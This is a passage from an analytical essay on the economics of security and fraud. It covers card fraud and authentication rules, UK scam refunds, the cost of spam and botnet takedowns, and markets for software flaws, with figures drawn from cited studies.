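British losses from copied cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. UK Finance attributes the decline, which began in 2008, to chips in Britain and their spread abroad. American results were much worse. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found that on debit networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which traditionally relied on signatures, the rate of fraud with copied cards did not fall between 2015 and 2021. It then fell by 0.9 cents, to 8.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2023. On debit networks that traditionally required a PIN, the rate fell between 2015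 and 2021, then rose by 0.5 cents, to 2.2 cents in 2023.

Total in-person fraud was 14.2 cents per $100 on the signature networks and 5.1 cents on the PIN networks. The rate was 1.0 cent in Australia and 0.7 cents in the EEA, although those figures include credit cards.

American chip cards kept their magnetic stripes, which thieves could still copy and use wherever a shop had no chip reader. Fuel pumps were a weak point for years because the networks postponed the liability shift for them until April 2021. The later fall in fraud on the signature networks fits that date, but it could have other causes, and there is no control group. Criminals were stealing more card data throughout this period, so losses might have been even higher without chips.

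The chip shift probably pushed some thieves out of shops and onto the internet, as the Federal Reserve and many others say, but it cannot explain the whole increase in online fraud. In the debit figures, the rate of card-not-present fraud had been rising since 2011, four years before the shift. If thieves had simply moved, in-person fraud should also have fallen as online fraud rose, but on the signature networks both rates were higher in 2021 than in 2015.

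### Strong customer authentication in Europe

European rules that took effect in 2020 generally require banks to verify electronic payments with two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. This is called *strong customer authentication*. If her bank skips the check, she does not have to pay for the fraud unless she was part of it. If the merchant or its bank did not support the check, they must compensate her bank. Because the law both required the check and shifted liability, it is difficult to separate the effects of the two.

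The EBA credits strong authentication with helping to reduce fraud. Card payments that used it had lower fraud rates than those that did not. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require strong authentication.

Europe's 17-fold gap is weak evidence about the effect of authentication, because Australia has a similar gap without Europe's general requirement to authenticate. AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* reports that Australians lost $10.75 to fraud per $1,000 they spent online with foreign merchants in the 2025 financial year, but only 75 cents per $1,000 with domestic ones, a 14-fold gap. Foreign payments appear to be much riskier with or without such a requirement.

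The comparison within Europe is better, but selection biases it in both directions. Banks can skip authentication for payments they consider low-risk, which should make authentication look less effective than it is. Criminals also look for these exempt payments, which makes it look more effective.

Britain kept the requirement after leaving the European Union and began enforcing it for online purchases in March 2022. Losses from card-not-present fraud fell from £412.5 million in 2021 to £360.5 million in 2023, then rose to £423.5 million in 2025. Cases rose by half between 2023 and 2025, to 3.2 million. UK Finance reports that criminals now trick customers into revealing their one-time codes and use them to make purchases or add the card to a phone.

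The average loss per case has fallen from £300 in 2016 to £132, which UK Finance credits partly to the checks. Total card fraud also fell, from 8.4 pence per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7 pence in 2025, but mostly before enforcement began. Authentication probably made stolen card numbers less useful, and thieves responded by deceiving cardholders.

### Refunds for tricked bank transfers

A thief who can persuade someone to reveal a code may also persuade her to send money. In an *authorized push payment scam*, the victim makes a bank transfer herself, perhaps for an investment that does not exist. Card rules do not cover such transfers. In the EEA, users bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024, mainly because of these scams.

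Britain had a voluntary code under which many large banks refunded victims. In 2023 its members returned 68% of the money their customers lost, while other firms returned 17%. Since October 7, 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required refunds of up to £85,000 for eligible domestic transfers. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. Receiving banks had previously paid almost nothing, even though they had opened the accounts that criminals used.

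The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the first year. For its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), Frontier collected monthly data from 23 firms, surveyed them and interviewed people in the industry. After adjusting for the season, it found that the value of scams was 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million transferred, so the fall did not come from people making fewer payments.

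UK Finance reports that losses from authorized fraud rose 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict this. But it counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the victim sends the money. An investment scam may take 18 months to come to light, so many of the claims closed in 2025 were for scams that predated the rule. When Frontier used claim dates and left out investment scams, the two sets of data broadly agreed. Because of the same delay, nobody yet knows whether the rule has reduced investment scams, the costliest kind.

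The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no control group for testing whether it caused the fall. Frontier compared firms with each other instead. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none.

One bad year can't explain this pattern, because the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, relative to their payments. The pattern would also appear if the worst firms were already catching up with their competitors, but the interviews support Frontier's explanation. At one firm outside the voluntary code, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls because of the new liability, and the firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Code members, which already refunded many victims,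 mostly described improvements to existing controls. Their biggest changes were to the accounts that received stolen money, where their liability was new.

Frontier found no evidence for economists' worry that people who expect a refund will take less care. Banks rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, though some banks said the standard was hard to apply. However, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in early 2025, so their behavior may change as more of them learn about it.

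Some scammers appear to have moved to payments the rule does not cover. Losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier's estimate of the net benefit depends heavily on how much of that increase the rule caused:

| Change | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured scams | 73 |
| Assumed fall in scams not yet reported | 18 |
| Rise in scams paid abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
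| Extra costs to payment firms | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit | −4 to 8 |

Without the two uncertain items in the middle of the table, the net benefit is £17 million to £29 million. But this counts the whole £73 million fall as an effect of the rule. If the rule caused less than about 60% of the fall, the measured savings would not cover even the lower estimate of the costs. The benefit could also be larger, because scams might have grown without the rule and the table leaves out the distress that victims avoided.

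The table leaves out refunds because they shift losses from victims to banks without reducing them. The share of losses that victims recovered rose from 54% to 65%, while the total that banks paid out stayed the same because there was less fraud. The regulator, the PSR (2026), reports that victims recovered a higher share in the first year, 88% or £173 million, but it counts only losses the rule covers.

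More recent figures are less encouraging. Refunds reached a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). Scams may be increasing again, or victims of older scams may simply have begun to claim.

### Payments wrongly declined

Making a bank pay for fraud can lead it to refuse too many honest payments. Suppose a customer places a $100 order for goods that cost the shop $80. If the shop bears the fraud risk, it gains $20 if she is honest and loses $80 if she is a thief, so it should accept the order unless the chance of fraud is above 20%.

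If the issuing bank bears the risk instead, it can lose $100 but earns a fee of only about 26 cents on a regulated American debit card, so it should decline the payment if the chance of fraud is above about 0.26%. In practice the bank may be more lenient, because a customer whose card is declined may switch to another bank's card. But with a fee that small, the bank still has less reason than the shop to want the sale to go through.

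Data on wrongly declined payments are poor. American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats* reports that half of merchants in a survey by Adyen had experienced them. That figure doesn't show how many sales the merchants lost, and Adyen has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells payment services.

Losing a small share of honest sales could cost more than a large reduction in fraud saves. The Kansas City Fed calculates that card-not-present fraud in the EEA cost 10.3 cents per €100 of remote spending in 2023. For shops with a 20% profit margin, losing just over half a percent of honest sales would cost as much as all of that fraud. It is impossible to tell whether strong authentication is worth its cost without knowing how many honest buyers fail or abandon the checks.

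### Less fraud, or different fraud?

The British refund rule is the best of the four tests because it changed incentives by different amounts for different firms. As Anderson's theory predicts, firms that had paid little in refunds reacted strongly, while those that had already refunded their customers reacted less, except where their liability was new. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that every firm had already taken into account the cost of fraud to everyone.

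A narrower version of McKenzie's position is still defensible. Once firms had to pay for more of the fraud, they still accepted most of it, and the further savings were not much larger than their cost. This is roughly what we would expect if firms had already taken the cheap precautions. The weak American results from chips can also support him, since a costly change of equipment did not bring in-person debit fraud close to European levels.

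People who worry about catastrophic misuse can accept all of this evidence and still consider it irrelevant to their concern. More than 99% of eligible British claims are below the £85,000 limit. The tests concern losses that a bank can pay many times over, so they don't show how liability works when the loss is more than the company is worth.

British banks stopped 70% of attempted unauthorized fraud by value before any money was lost, which gives some support to defenses at later steps. But the refund rule shows the limits of relying on banks. About 69% of scams by number, and 30% by value, begin on online platforms such as social networks, which pay nothing toward the refunds. Banks have difficulty stopping investment scams because the victim wants the payment to go through. The platform that showed the victim the advertisement may be better able to prevent the scam.

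Liability shifts therefore seem to reduce the fraud they cover, especially when the party that now pays had neglected cheap precautions. They do much less about thieves who can switch to another method. The clearest example is British transfers, where the rise in scams paid abroad equals more than half of the measured fall at home. Thieves also adapted to authentication codes for cards, but they kept using cards and changed how they got past the check.

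Better data could narrow the disagreement. Researchers should repeat Frontier's comparison in 2027 or later, once victims have discovered most of the investment scams from the rule's first year. They should include transfers abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, counted by the date the victim sent the money. A country that introduces a similar rule could apply it to some banks a year before others, which would provide the missing control group. Banks could also publish how many payments they decline and how many of the affected customers later prove to be honest.

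## Can pressure on a few companies reduce spam?

A regulator can make a bank refund scam victims because the bank is easy to find and able to pay. Spammers hide, and each message wastes only a second or two of its recipient's time, so nobody has much reason to chase them. Email also remains as open as its designers made it. Spam is therefore a good test of whether pressure on the companies that spammers depend on can reduce a tolerated loss without fixing the weakness behind it.

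### Why spam costs so little to send

Email's designers let any computer deliver a message to any mailbox, without charging senders or checking who they were. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) puts the cost of advertising by post at $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters. Spammers for hire reportedly charged a bit under $80 per million emails, making an email at least 3,000 times cheaper than a letter.

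One remedy would be to charge senders a small fee and pay it to recipients. The economists Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, were lukewarm about this idea. No system exists for attaching payments to emails, and criminals could hijack other people's accounts, send thousands of messages to themselves and collect the fees.

Email providers settled on filtering instead. A provider can install a filter without waiting for anyone else, and its users benefit immediately. SSH and IPsec spread for the same reason when other security protocols did not.

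Spammers adapted to each new filter. When providers blocked the addresses of known spamming computers, spammers turned to *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers. When filters looked for repeated wording, spammers varied every message. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a summary of Rao and Reiley's paper by the journal's editor, gives an example from Yahoo, which let users vote on whether a message was spam. Over four months in 2009, 63% of the "not spam" votes came from accounts that had never voted "spam". Spammers also hired people to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The advertised wage fell from nearly $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1 in 2009.

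### Twenty-eight sales

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet called Storm to find out whether spam was profitable. Storm's owners sent orders to its infected computers through other infected computers that acted as intermediaries. The researchers deliberately infected eight of their own machines, which became intermediaries, and changed the web links in the orders that passed through them. Storm then sent the same spam to the same people, but the links led to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy.

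| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Emails accepted by a mail server | 82.7 million | 24% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The copy showed an error message at the checkout, so the researchers had to assume that all 28 people would have gone through with the purchase. Their orders came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 for every million emails. Spammers usually advertise for a separate seller, who pays them a commission. If the commission is half the price, the most a spammer can afford to pay for delivery is:

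Break-even cost = sales per million emails × average price × commission

= 0.0806 × $97.57 × 0.5 = $3.93 per million emails

At $80 per million emails, sending this spam would have cost about $28,000 and earned less than $1,400. Storm kept sending it, and Kanich and colleagues suspect that the botnet's owners were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves and paid only the cost of running the botnet. The researchers' machines handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so the whole campaign may have sold $9,500 of goods each day it ran.

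With only 28 sales, chance could easily have produced 19 or 40 instead, and Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rate to other spam. But a business with such a thin margin should be sensitive to small increases in cost. A charge of 0.0004 cents per email would have taken the whole commission, if there had been some way to make the spammer pay it rather than the owner of the hijacked computer.

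### What spam costs everyone else

Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue. According to Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), they calculated the harm by adding the cost of anti-spam technology to the cost to users of dealing with the messages that got past it. Their revenue estimate relied on computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations.

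The revenue figure looks reasonable. At about 100 billion spam messages a day, $200 million a year works out to $5.50 per million messages, not far from Storm's $7.86, although the two estimates are not fully independent. The ratio is rougher, since Digitopoly puts the spammers' benefit at $300 million, which would reduce the ratio to 67, while counting costs outside the United States would raise it.

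Even at 67 to 1, spam is very different from the fraud that a shop accepts to keep its honest customers, because almost all of the loss falls on others rather than the spammer. However, some of the $20 billion is spent on defense, and providers would save that money only if spam fell far enough for them to do without much of their filtering.

The amount of spam that reaches users is a poor guide to how much spammers send. In 2023 Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, more than 99.9% of the total by its own count, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). That leaves at most 15 million a day reaching Gmail users. A better filter can remove almost all spam from the inbox while spammers send as much as before, or more to compensate. The provider still has to pay to sort it.

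### Disconnecting the botnets

In November 2008 two internet carriers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company. Its computers controlled botnets that sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, saw delivery attempts fall by about 60%. When McColo briefly reconnected through another carrier, Telia, its botnets started sending again, and Telia cut the connection within hours.

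Other organizations reported falls of anywhere from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures probably came from places that counted spam only after a blocklist had removed the easy cases. Suppose a provider received 1,000 spam messages a day, 600 of them from McColo's botnets. Its blocklist stopped 95% of those and 70% of the rest:

| | Before the shutdown | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spam received | 1,000 | 400 |
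| Stopped by the blocklist | 850 | 280 |
| Left for other filters | 150 | 120 |

Spam received falls by 60%, but the amount that gets past the blocklist falls by only 20%. The blocklist also appears to get worse, stopping 70% of spam instead of 85%.

In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009), the Cambridge researcher Richard Clayton reports this pattern at an internet provider. Before the shutdown, the provider discarded up to 900,000 emails a day because they were addressed to mailboxes that did not exist. Afterwards, it discarded about 50,000 a day. Blocklists also became less effective, and not all recipients noticed the full drop, as Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) points out. McColo's botnets had mostly sent the kind of spam that simple defenses already caught.

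Spam began to increase again within two weeks, and after four months Google's figures were back to their old level. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that volume recovered fully, even though 87% of the regions that sent spam had seen some reduction. The shutdown took away the spammers' hosting, which they could buy elsewhere, but did not reduce the demand for their pills.

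A later operation against the Rustock botnet was more thorough. Rustock had infected over a million computers and could send 30 billion emails a day. In March 2011, Microsoft, the drug company Pfizer and others used court orders in the United States and the Netherlands to seize its control servers in several places at once. Global spam fell by a third at about the same time.

### Following the money

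Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a part of the business that spammers would find harder to replace. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), they collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, and made more than 100 purchases from the sites. One email advertising Viagra came from the Grum botnet. Its link used a domain name registered with a Russian company and led to a computer in Brazil. The payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

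Spammers had many options at most of these steps, but few in banking. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and software, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). Virus Bulletin doubted that closing them would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

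The researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to banks known to serve spammers. Discover's *How to stop spammers* notes that this raises civil liberties questions, but that similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling.

Card networks and brand owners soon tried something similar. In June 2011 Visa began classifying online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in capital. It also increased its fines. Brand owners made test purchases to find out which bank handled a counterfeiter's payments, then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank if the bank did not act.

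*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed the banking arrangements of 40 of these sellers over two years. A seller can replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars. Losing a bank is much worse, because banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, in case customers demand their money back. A seller with sales of $1 million a month could therefore have $600,000 at stake, and might need weeks to find another bank.

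A sustained campaign against sellers of counterfeit software nearly wiped out their credit card sales. A less careful effort against pharmacies did less damage, although some closed and others lost orders or turned to riskier ways of taking payment. These sales results show that the pressure hurt the business behind spam, but not how much less spam people received.

Payment pressure has also worked against criminals who don't send spam. In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) studied services that flood a website with traffic for a fee and found that interfering with their payments limited what they could do.

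### Rules for senders

The United States tried to regulate the senders. The CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004, allows companies to send unsolicited advertising if they identify themselves honestly and stop when the recipient asks. Legitimate retailers therefore have a reason to provide an unsubscribe link, but someone who already commits a crime by hijacking computers has hardly any. Four years later, by an estimate that Kanich and colleagues cite, spammers were sending over 120 billion messages a day. There might have been more without the law, but it did not end spam.

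Google and Yahoo have more power over senders than the law does, because they can refuse to deliver a message. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Google announced rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Since February 2024 these senders have had to *authenticate* their mail, which means proving that it comes from the domain shown in the sender's address. They must also make it easy to unsubscribe. Yahoo introduced similar rules. Google enforces its rules automatically. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that when a sender fails a check, Gmail slows delivery of the sender's mail and returns an error code identifying the problem.

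Senders responded quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains adopted some form of authentication in the first 60 days of 2024. It also cites Google's results from later that year, which showed Gmail users receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion. Valimail sells authentication services, and Google was measuring its own policy.

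The reduction of 265 billion messages equals only about 18 days of the unwanted mail that Gmail was blocking in 2023. It also doesn't measure the fall in spam, because some of the missing messages were probably honest newsletters whose senders have since fixed their settings, and spammers can authenticate mail from their own domains. Authentication mainly stops criminals from impersonating others and lets filters assess each domain by its record.

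### How much spam is there now?

After more than 20 years of filters, laws and takedowns, spam still made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). Before the Rustock takedown in 2011, the share was probably about 75%, since spam fell by a third afterwards and this reduced all email traffic by a quarter. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different sources, and the share would also fall if people sent more legitimate email.

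By April 2025, AI was generating at least 51% of the spam examined by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, according to Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*. The share was only about 14% for emails in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The researchers examined unwanted and malicious emails sent from February 2022 onward. They trained a program to recognize AI-written text, as KBI.Media's *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI* describes. To measure how often the program was wrong, they assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

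Spammers use AI to correct their grammar and to produce many versions of the same message. Asaf Cidon, a researcher, is not worried as long as AI-generated spam remains text, according to Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. Storm's economics also suggest that AI will make little difference to mass advertising, because the cost of writing a message hardly matters when it goes to hundreds of millions of people. If AI doubled the number of buyers, Storm's break-even cost would rise from $3.93 to $7.86 per million emails, still a tenth of the commercial price of delivery. AI should make more difference to fraud aimed at particular people, where writing a convincing message takes work.

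Filters may also have to change. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites evidence that older filters, which rely on signals such as keywords and the sender's reputation, do much worse on messages that AI has rephrased. The study tested two language models as replacements, using real and AI-generated emails. They were good at recognizing phishing but had trouble distinguishing spam from legitimate mail. That distinction is partly subjective, since one person may want a newsletter that another considers spam.

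### When does a choke point work?

A choke point is useful only if attackers cannot easily replace what they lose. Suppose a seller of counterfeit pills makes $200,000 a month. Each time it loses its bank, it forfeits $300,000 and a month's profit. If that happens every *T* months, its profit over the period is:

Profit = $200,000 × (*T* − 1) − $300,000

The seller breaks even at *T* = 2.5 months. Closing the seller's account every two months will put it out of business, while closing it once a year will reduce its profit by only about a fifth. Doing the same damage by taking away $10 web addresses would require removing 20,000 of them a month. This may be why persistent complaints did so much more harm to the software sellers than a single disconnection did to McColo's customers.

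Someone also has to gain from keeping up the pressure. Brand owners were losing sales to counterfeiters, so they were willing to pay for test purchases year after year. The threat of fines gave banks a reason to respond. People who hated spam benefited without doing anything. The Dutch internet providers had no comparable reason to look for infected computers, and missed most of them.

The attackers must also be identifiable. A test purchase shows which bank takes payments for counterfeit pills, so the card network can act without cutting off honest pharmacies. Blocking every payment to a foreign bank would be easier but would hurt its other customers. Finally, the attackers must depend on the service. Pill sellers need card payments, but a criminal who uses email to steal passwords doesn't need a merchant account. Pressure on banks may therefore change the kind of spam sent more than the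 amount.

The rules for bulk senders have two advantages over the campaigns against hosts and banks. Google checks every message as it arrives, so the pressure does not depend on anyone's continued enthusiasm, and companies can reach Gmail inboxes only through Google. But this also means that an honest company whose mail Google blocks by mistake has no other way to reach those inboxes.

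## Does a market in software flaws make software safer?

An attacker cannot use a flaw against people who have installed the fix, whereas a spammer who loses one bank can find another. Software companies therefore pay outsiders to report flaws, while brokers and governments pay for flaws that they hope nobody will fix. How much safer the fixes make software depends on how many flaws remain and how quickly programmers add new ones.

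### One flaw, three buyers

Suppose a researcher finds a zero-day vulnerability in a popular phone. To show that it matters, she writes an *exploit*, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of more than 200 zero-day exploits, Ablon and Bogart (2017) found that the median exploit took 22 days to develop once someone had discovered the flaw.

She can report the flaw to the phone's maker for a bug bounty. In October 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million, for a chain of flaws as powerful as those that commercial spyware uses. Bonuses could take the payment above $5 million. Most bounties are far smaller. She could instead sell the exploit to a broker, who resells it, mainly to governments. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way to take over an iPhone without any action by its owner.

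The third buyer is a government, which may want the exploit for spying or police work. Governments rarely publish what they pay, but RAND estimated that an American military program would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working. That is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year, an amount that covers much more than the price of a flaw.

These prices are a poor measure of security. A broker pays for a complete, reliable attack and for the seller's silence, while a company will often pay for a report of a single flaw. An iPhone exploit may be expensive because the flaws are hard to find or because many governments want to read people's messages. A cheap exploit may mean that a product has many flaws or that nobody wants to attack it. Ablon and Bogart concluded that labor accounts for less than half the cost of a zero-day exploit, and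 that a serious attacker can get an affordable one for almost any target.

The phone's owner is much better off if the maker buys the flaw, because the maker will fix it, while a government will probably keep it secret until somebody else finds it. The exploits in Ablon and Bogart's data lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than 18 months. Those that the developers had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years. An exploit seller at the company Exodus gave a similar average of about a year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

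Fixing a flaw doesn't protect users immediately. RAND found that minor updates came out every 20 days on average for mobile phones but only every 178 days for industrial control systems. Many users then take months to install them. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

### Few flaws or many?

According to the *depletion* argument, fixing flaws protects people only if it removes a large share of them. Suppose a government secretly knows of one flaw in a program, and the program's maker finds and fixes 50 flaws at random. If the program had 100 flaws, there is a 50% chance that the maker has fixed the government's. If it had 10,000, the chance is 0.5%, and the government could easily find another even if its flaw were fixed.

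New code adds to the supply. If programmers add the same number of flaws every year and the maker fixes a constant share of those that exist, the stock settles at:

Stock = flaws added per year ÷ share fixed per year

If a company adds 1,000 flaws to its software each year and fixes 20% of the existing ones, the total will level off at about 5,000. The company can then fix 1,000 flaws every year, and pay a bounty for each, without its software becoming any safer. To halve the total, it must either fix 40% of its flaws each year or add only 500.

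### Rescorla's doubts

Long before he wrote about AI, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper first presented in 2004, asked whether researchers should report flaws at all. Once a vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw and use it against everyone who hasn't updated. Call the harm from these attacks *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no harm unless a criminal finds the same flaw. In that case the criminal's secret attacks do harm *C*<sub>priv</sub>, and the public attacks follow once someone notices. If *p* is the chance that a criminal finds the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected harm only if:

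*p*(*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

Suppose the public attacks would do $10 million of harm and the secret ones $2 million. Reporting then makes sense only if *p* is above 83%. If automatic updates reduced the harm from public attacks to $1 million, the threshold would fall to 33%. Rescorla therefore recommended putting more effort into faster patching.

He also looked for signs of depletion in a public database of flaws. For four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, he found no clear decline in the rate at which people discovered flaws. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a convincing decline. On the most favorable reading of his data, flaws had a half-life of a few years (the paper gives both 2.5 and 3.5), but he could not rule out that there was no depletion.

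Even if criminals eventually found every flaw, a delay would have some value, since people prefer harm later to harm now. Rescorla calculated that, at a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if secret attacks would add more than 12% to the total harm. At a 12% discount rate, the threshold rises to 52%. Secret attacks add 20% in the example above, so reporting is worthwhile at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

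Rescorla objected to the routine publication of more flaws of familiar kinds, but he thought that research into new kinds of flaw, or into automatic ways to find flaws, might well be worthwhile.

### The case of OpenBSD

The weakest part of this analysis was the data. The database often did not record that old versions of a program contained a flaw, so Rescorla could not be sure how old each flaw was. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter replied with a more careful study, *Milk or Wine*, which looked at OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers were known for their attention to security. They examined its source code by hand to find when each of 140 flaws first appeared.

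Of these, 87 were already present in the version released in May 1998, where the study began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that people had found about two-thirds of all the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

This depletion is real but slow. Half of the old flaws that people found had gone undiscovered for more than 2.6 years. OpenBSD was also a favorable case. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly because fixing flaws was unlikely to help less careful projects if it made no difference there.

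A decline in reported flaws is hard to interpret without knowing how hard people were looking, because it may mean fewer flaws or fewer searchers. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that in two projects, Mozilla and the web server Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became safer with time, but their developers did not necessarily write safer new code. In terms of the formula, people removed old flaws while programmers kept adding new ones.

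### How often do two people find the same flaw?

If flaws are scarce, independent searchers should keep finding the same ones. Ablon and Bogart could test this because a group of exploit developers gave them rare access to its private records for 2002 to 2016. Outsiders had found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws the group held after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

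Ablon and Bogart thought such a small overlap could mean that flaws are plentiful, very hard to find, or both. If they are plentiful, disclosing one protects users only modestly, because an attacker can use another. If they are hard to find, a government can keep one secret with little risk that an enemy has it too. Either explanation gives some support to stockpiling flaws, though Ablon and Bogart added that even a small chance of rediscovery might be too much if the consequences were severe.

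In the earlier example, a 40% chance of rediscovery would justify reporting a flaw when automatic updates limit the damage, but not when patching is slow. The true rate is probably higher, since the study counted only flaws that outsiders made public and so missed rediscoveries that criminals or foreign spies kept secret. But not everyone who rediscovers a flaw is a criminal.

### Removing the cause

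None of these studies tested what happens when programmers stop adding a certain kind of flaw. Google has since tested this with *memory-safety* flaws, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. An attacker can often use such a flaw to take control. Programmers using the older languages C and C++ have to avoid these flaws themselves, while newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically.

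Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages but left most of the old code in place. Memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24%, as Google (2024) reported, and dropped below 20% in 2025.

It may seem odd that flaws fell so fast while most of the code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that most flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the older ones. If flaws last *L* years on average, the density of flaws in code that is *t* years old, compared with new code, is:

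Relative density = *e*<sup>−*t*/*L*</sup>

In Android and Google's Chromium browser project, *L*, the average lifetime of a flaw, was about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code had about one-seventh as many flaws per line as new code. Once new code is nearly free of such flaws, ordinary repairs steadily reduce the number left in older code.

The Android results therefore support both sides of the older debate. They fit Ozment and Schechter's evidence that old flaws run out and Rescorla's suspicion that finding flaws one by one achieves little while programmers keep adding more. Google described the search for memory-safety flaws as treating symptoms.

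*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) estimates a density of 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is based on one flaw, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines, and the C and C++ code has had many more years of scrutiny. But even if researchers found 50 more flaws in the Rust code, its density would be only about a hundredth that of the C and C++ code.

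Google also found that the safer language saved work. It had to withdraw medium and large changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and reviewers spent 25% less time on Rust changes. Some of the difference may reflect which tasks programmers chose to do in Rust. If the difference is mostly due to the language, switching to Rust is the kind of redesign that McKenzie's argument allows for, since it removes much of a loss without inconveniencing customers. Google was also paying for the constant repairs, which helped, and it cites their rising cost as the reason for the change.

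Rust does not prevent every kind of flaw. For example, a program written in it can still let the wrong person log in. Companies with a lot of old code and few programmers may also find the change harder than Google did.

### Who pays when software fails?

Many vendors have had less reason than Google to remove the causes of flaws, because they seldom pay for the damage. Customers usually accept a license that disclaims most responsibility. A hospital patient whose records leak has accepted no such license, but American courts often refuse damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. She may also have to prove which flaw the thieves used and that a careful vendor would have avoided it. The vendor can blame the thieves or the hospital's failure to update.

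The European Union has adopted two laws that change this. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most products that contain software. From September 11, 2026, it requires manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. From December 11, 2027, they must not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and they must generally provide security updates for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

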